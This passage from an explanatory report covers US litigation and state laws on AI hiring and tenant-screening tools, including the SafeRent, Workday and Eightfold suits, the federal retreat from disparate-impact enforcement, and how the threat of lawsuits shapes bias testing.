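The December 2023 order banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and required it to delete its images and the models it had built from them. Rite Aid paid no fine or compensation. As in the other case, the practice had ended before the remedy came. Rite Aid stopped using the system in 2020, the year Reuters published an investigation of it, and closed its last stores in 2025.

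### Suits against vendors

The clearest example of a lawsuit changing a vendor's product is the case against SafeRent, which sells landlords a score for prospective tenants. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who used a government housing voucher, sued in 2022 after SafeRent's score led a landlord to turn her down. She argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored vouchers, which guarantee landlords part of the rent.

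SafeRent denied wrongdoing and settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million. It agreed to stop, for five years, supplying the score for many applicants with vouchers, and to have outside experts validate any replacement. It is unknown whether more voucher holders then found homes. Louis had reason to look for a vendor because the management company had told her an outside screening service rejected her.

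The suit against Workday is much larger. More than 11,500 organisations use its human-resources software, and some switch on features that rank applicants or compare them with a job posting. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

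US discrimination law binds employers, employment agencies and their agents. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court found it plausible that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had handed it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) attributes the ruling partly to the court's wish to avoid loopholes in liability.

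The court also rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, which left the disparate impact theory. Under that theory, a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them.

As Strydom (2026) explains in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the court's version of agency covers what Workday's own AI does but not screening on criteria an employer chose. If the Manhattan employer's tool scored women too low, the vendor could be liable for the scores, while the employer would probably have to defend its decision to interview only people who scored at least 80.

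No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. In May 2025 the judge provisionally let Mobley's age claim proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over, and more than 15,000 people have since joined. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn the case into a class action over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age group. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

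### What the Workday plaintiffs cannot find out

To belong to the age-discrimination group, a person must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which is based on the court filings, reports that Workday argues there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations cover 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants described the same rejection or silence from both sets of employers.

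Workday uses this to argue that the software made no difference. It also shows that applicants can infer little from a rejection, since fewer than one in five of those employers had the features on and rejection emails didn't identify which ones. Rejection is also the normal result. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, when Workday's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about 13 applications per offer.

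A notice from each employer would have settled much of this question before the lawsuit began. New York City requires such notices for the tools its law covers, but the great majority of people who applied through Workday were presumably seeking jobs elsewhere.

The plaintiffs have also had trouble getting data. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data secret under attorney-client privilege. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the judge's reasons were that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and the company had not submitted the results to a regulator. The judge also held that Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentions its bias testing, so a vendor can tell customers that it tests its tools and still withhold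 the results in a lawsuit.

The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because the company has no legal right to obtain them on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the records. Critics of deployer duties describe this problem of divided responsibility, and the lawsuit has not solved it so far. Workday says the data the plaintiffs did obtain contains no ages, so their expert could not analyse the claim joined by 15,000 people. The judge did order Workday to hand over its own workforce reports, because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

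A higher court could also end the age claim years after it began. Two federal appeals courts have held that the age-discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, HR Dive reports. The California judge disagreed. In July 2026 the judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's running list of rulings, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Class actions also depend on their lawyers, and in January 2026 the same judge said there was evidence that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

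### Credit-reporting law and the Eightfold suit

The plaintiffs suing Eightfold AI, another hiring-software vendor, avoid most of these problems because they do not have to prove discrimination. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, which began in January 2026, they argue that the company's scores are "consumer reports" under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, the US law on credit and background checks. Eightfold disputes the allegations. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) described this legal theory in October as still being tested.

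If the plaintiffs win, an employer would have to tell applicants that it was obtaining a report about them, get their permission, and give them a copy before rejecting them because of it. Applicants could dispute errors with the vendor. Landlords already have to tell tenants when they reject them because of a screening report, and name the company that supplied it.

A wilful breach carries damages of $100 to $1,000 per person without proof of loss. A vendor that wilfully broke the law for 10,000 applicants could owe $1 million to $10 million. The suit uses liability to enforce disclosure duties much like those in Colorado's new law. Its main advantage for applicants is that they can win by proving nobody told them about the score, which is much easier than proving the score was unfair. Winning would not make the score fairer, though an applicant could correct the facts behind it.

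### Unintended discrimination after the federal retreat

Disparate impact matters especially for hiring software because vendors and employers seldom set out to exclude a group, and a model's bias usually comes from its data. The EEOC at first supported Mobley's case against Workday. The agency relied on its own guidance about AI and unequal effects, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

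In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the EEOC stopped bringing them. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race to even out their results.

The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* lists three limits that the opinion would place on such claims. Employers would need only a modest business reason for a practice, and plaintiffs would have to offer strong proof that it caused the gap and identify an alternative that works equally well. If courts adopted those limits, a woman suing the Manhattan employer could not rely on selection rates of 15% and 25% alone. She would have to separate the effect of the score from differences between applicants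 and from recruiters' choices, which would require the kind of testing data that the Workday plaintiffs failed to get. She would also have to show that a different tool or cut-off would find equally good salespeople.

The DOJ opinion is not a court ruling. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal and state law. But the opinion may already affect what employers do. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that it complicates their decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias.

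Several states have moved the other way.

| State | Rule on unequal results | Duty to disclose | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group | Tell employees that AI is in use | In force since 1 January 2026; the state has postponed its detailed rules |
| New York State | A practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, whatever its motive | None specific to AI | Signed on 19 December 2025 |
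| Connecticut | Using an automated tool is no defence to a discrimination claim | Written notice, including the tool's trade name | Notice duties start on 1 October 2027 |

Illinois comes closest to regulating only results, since an employer breaks its law if the employer's tool discriminates, however careful the paperwork. The law also bans the use of zip codes, but a model could pick up much the same information from an applicant's school. Cunningham and Witt (2026) note in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the statute leaves the timing and content of the notices to rules that the state had postponed as of June. Employers therefore have to notify people without knowing exactly how.

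According to Hall's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, New York's amendment mostly codifies what the state's courts already accepted. It matters in practice because state courts can apply it whatever happens to the federal theory. Hall adds that bias audit data, such as a published ratio of 0.6, could support a claim. The employer would then have to show that the tool is a business necessity and that no less discriminatory practice would serve as well.

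### How firms respond to the threat of a lawsuit

Lawsuits are slow. SafeRent settled after about two and a half years, while the Workday case will take four years to reach a hearing on whether it can proceed as a class action. The ICO took about 15 months to audit several vendors and publish its findings.

But firms may act before anyone wins a case, and vendors have more reason to do so than most employers. An employer that expected to pay $365,000 if caught, the amount iTutorGroup paid, would spend $20,000 a year on testing only if it saw more than a 5% yearly chance of being caught and thought testing would remove the risk. Now suppose a vendor faces a class of one million applicants who could each win $1,000. Even a 1% chance of losing would cost it $10 million on average, far more than the $1.2 million that the vendor in the earlier example needed to test and retrain its model. The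 threat of a lawsuit is strongest when one product reaches many people, and fixing such a product also does the most good.

Law firms' advice offers some sign of this. Maatman and colleagues tell companies that use AI in hiring to run bias tests under a lawyer's direction so that the results stay privileged, and Hall suggests that employers consider privileged audits. Fear of lawsuits may be producing more testing than New York's law has, and some of that testing may lead to repairs. Because the tests are secret, applicants and researchers cannot tell whether a vendor fixed a bad result or ignored it.

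Disclosure duties limit this secrecy, because an employer cannot claim privilege over a result that the law makes it publish. The judge in the Workday case treated the fact that the company had given nothing to a regulator as a point in its favour. A duty to publish would therefore give plaintiffs evidence they could not otherwise get, but it would also give firms a reason to avoid that duty.

Connecticut's courts and human-rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. An employer that wants credit for its tests will generally have to show them to the other side, including any that found a problem the employer didn't fix.
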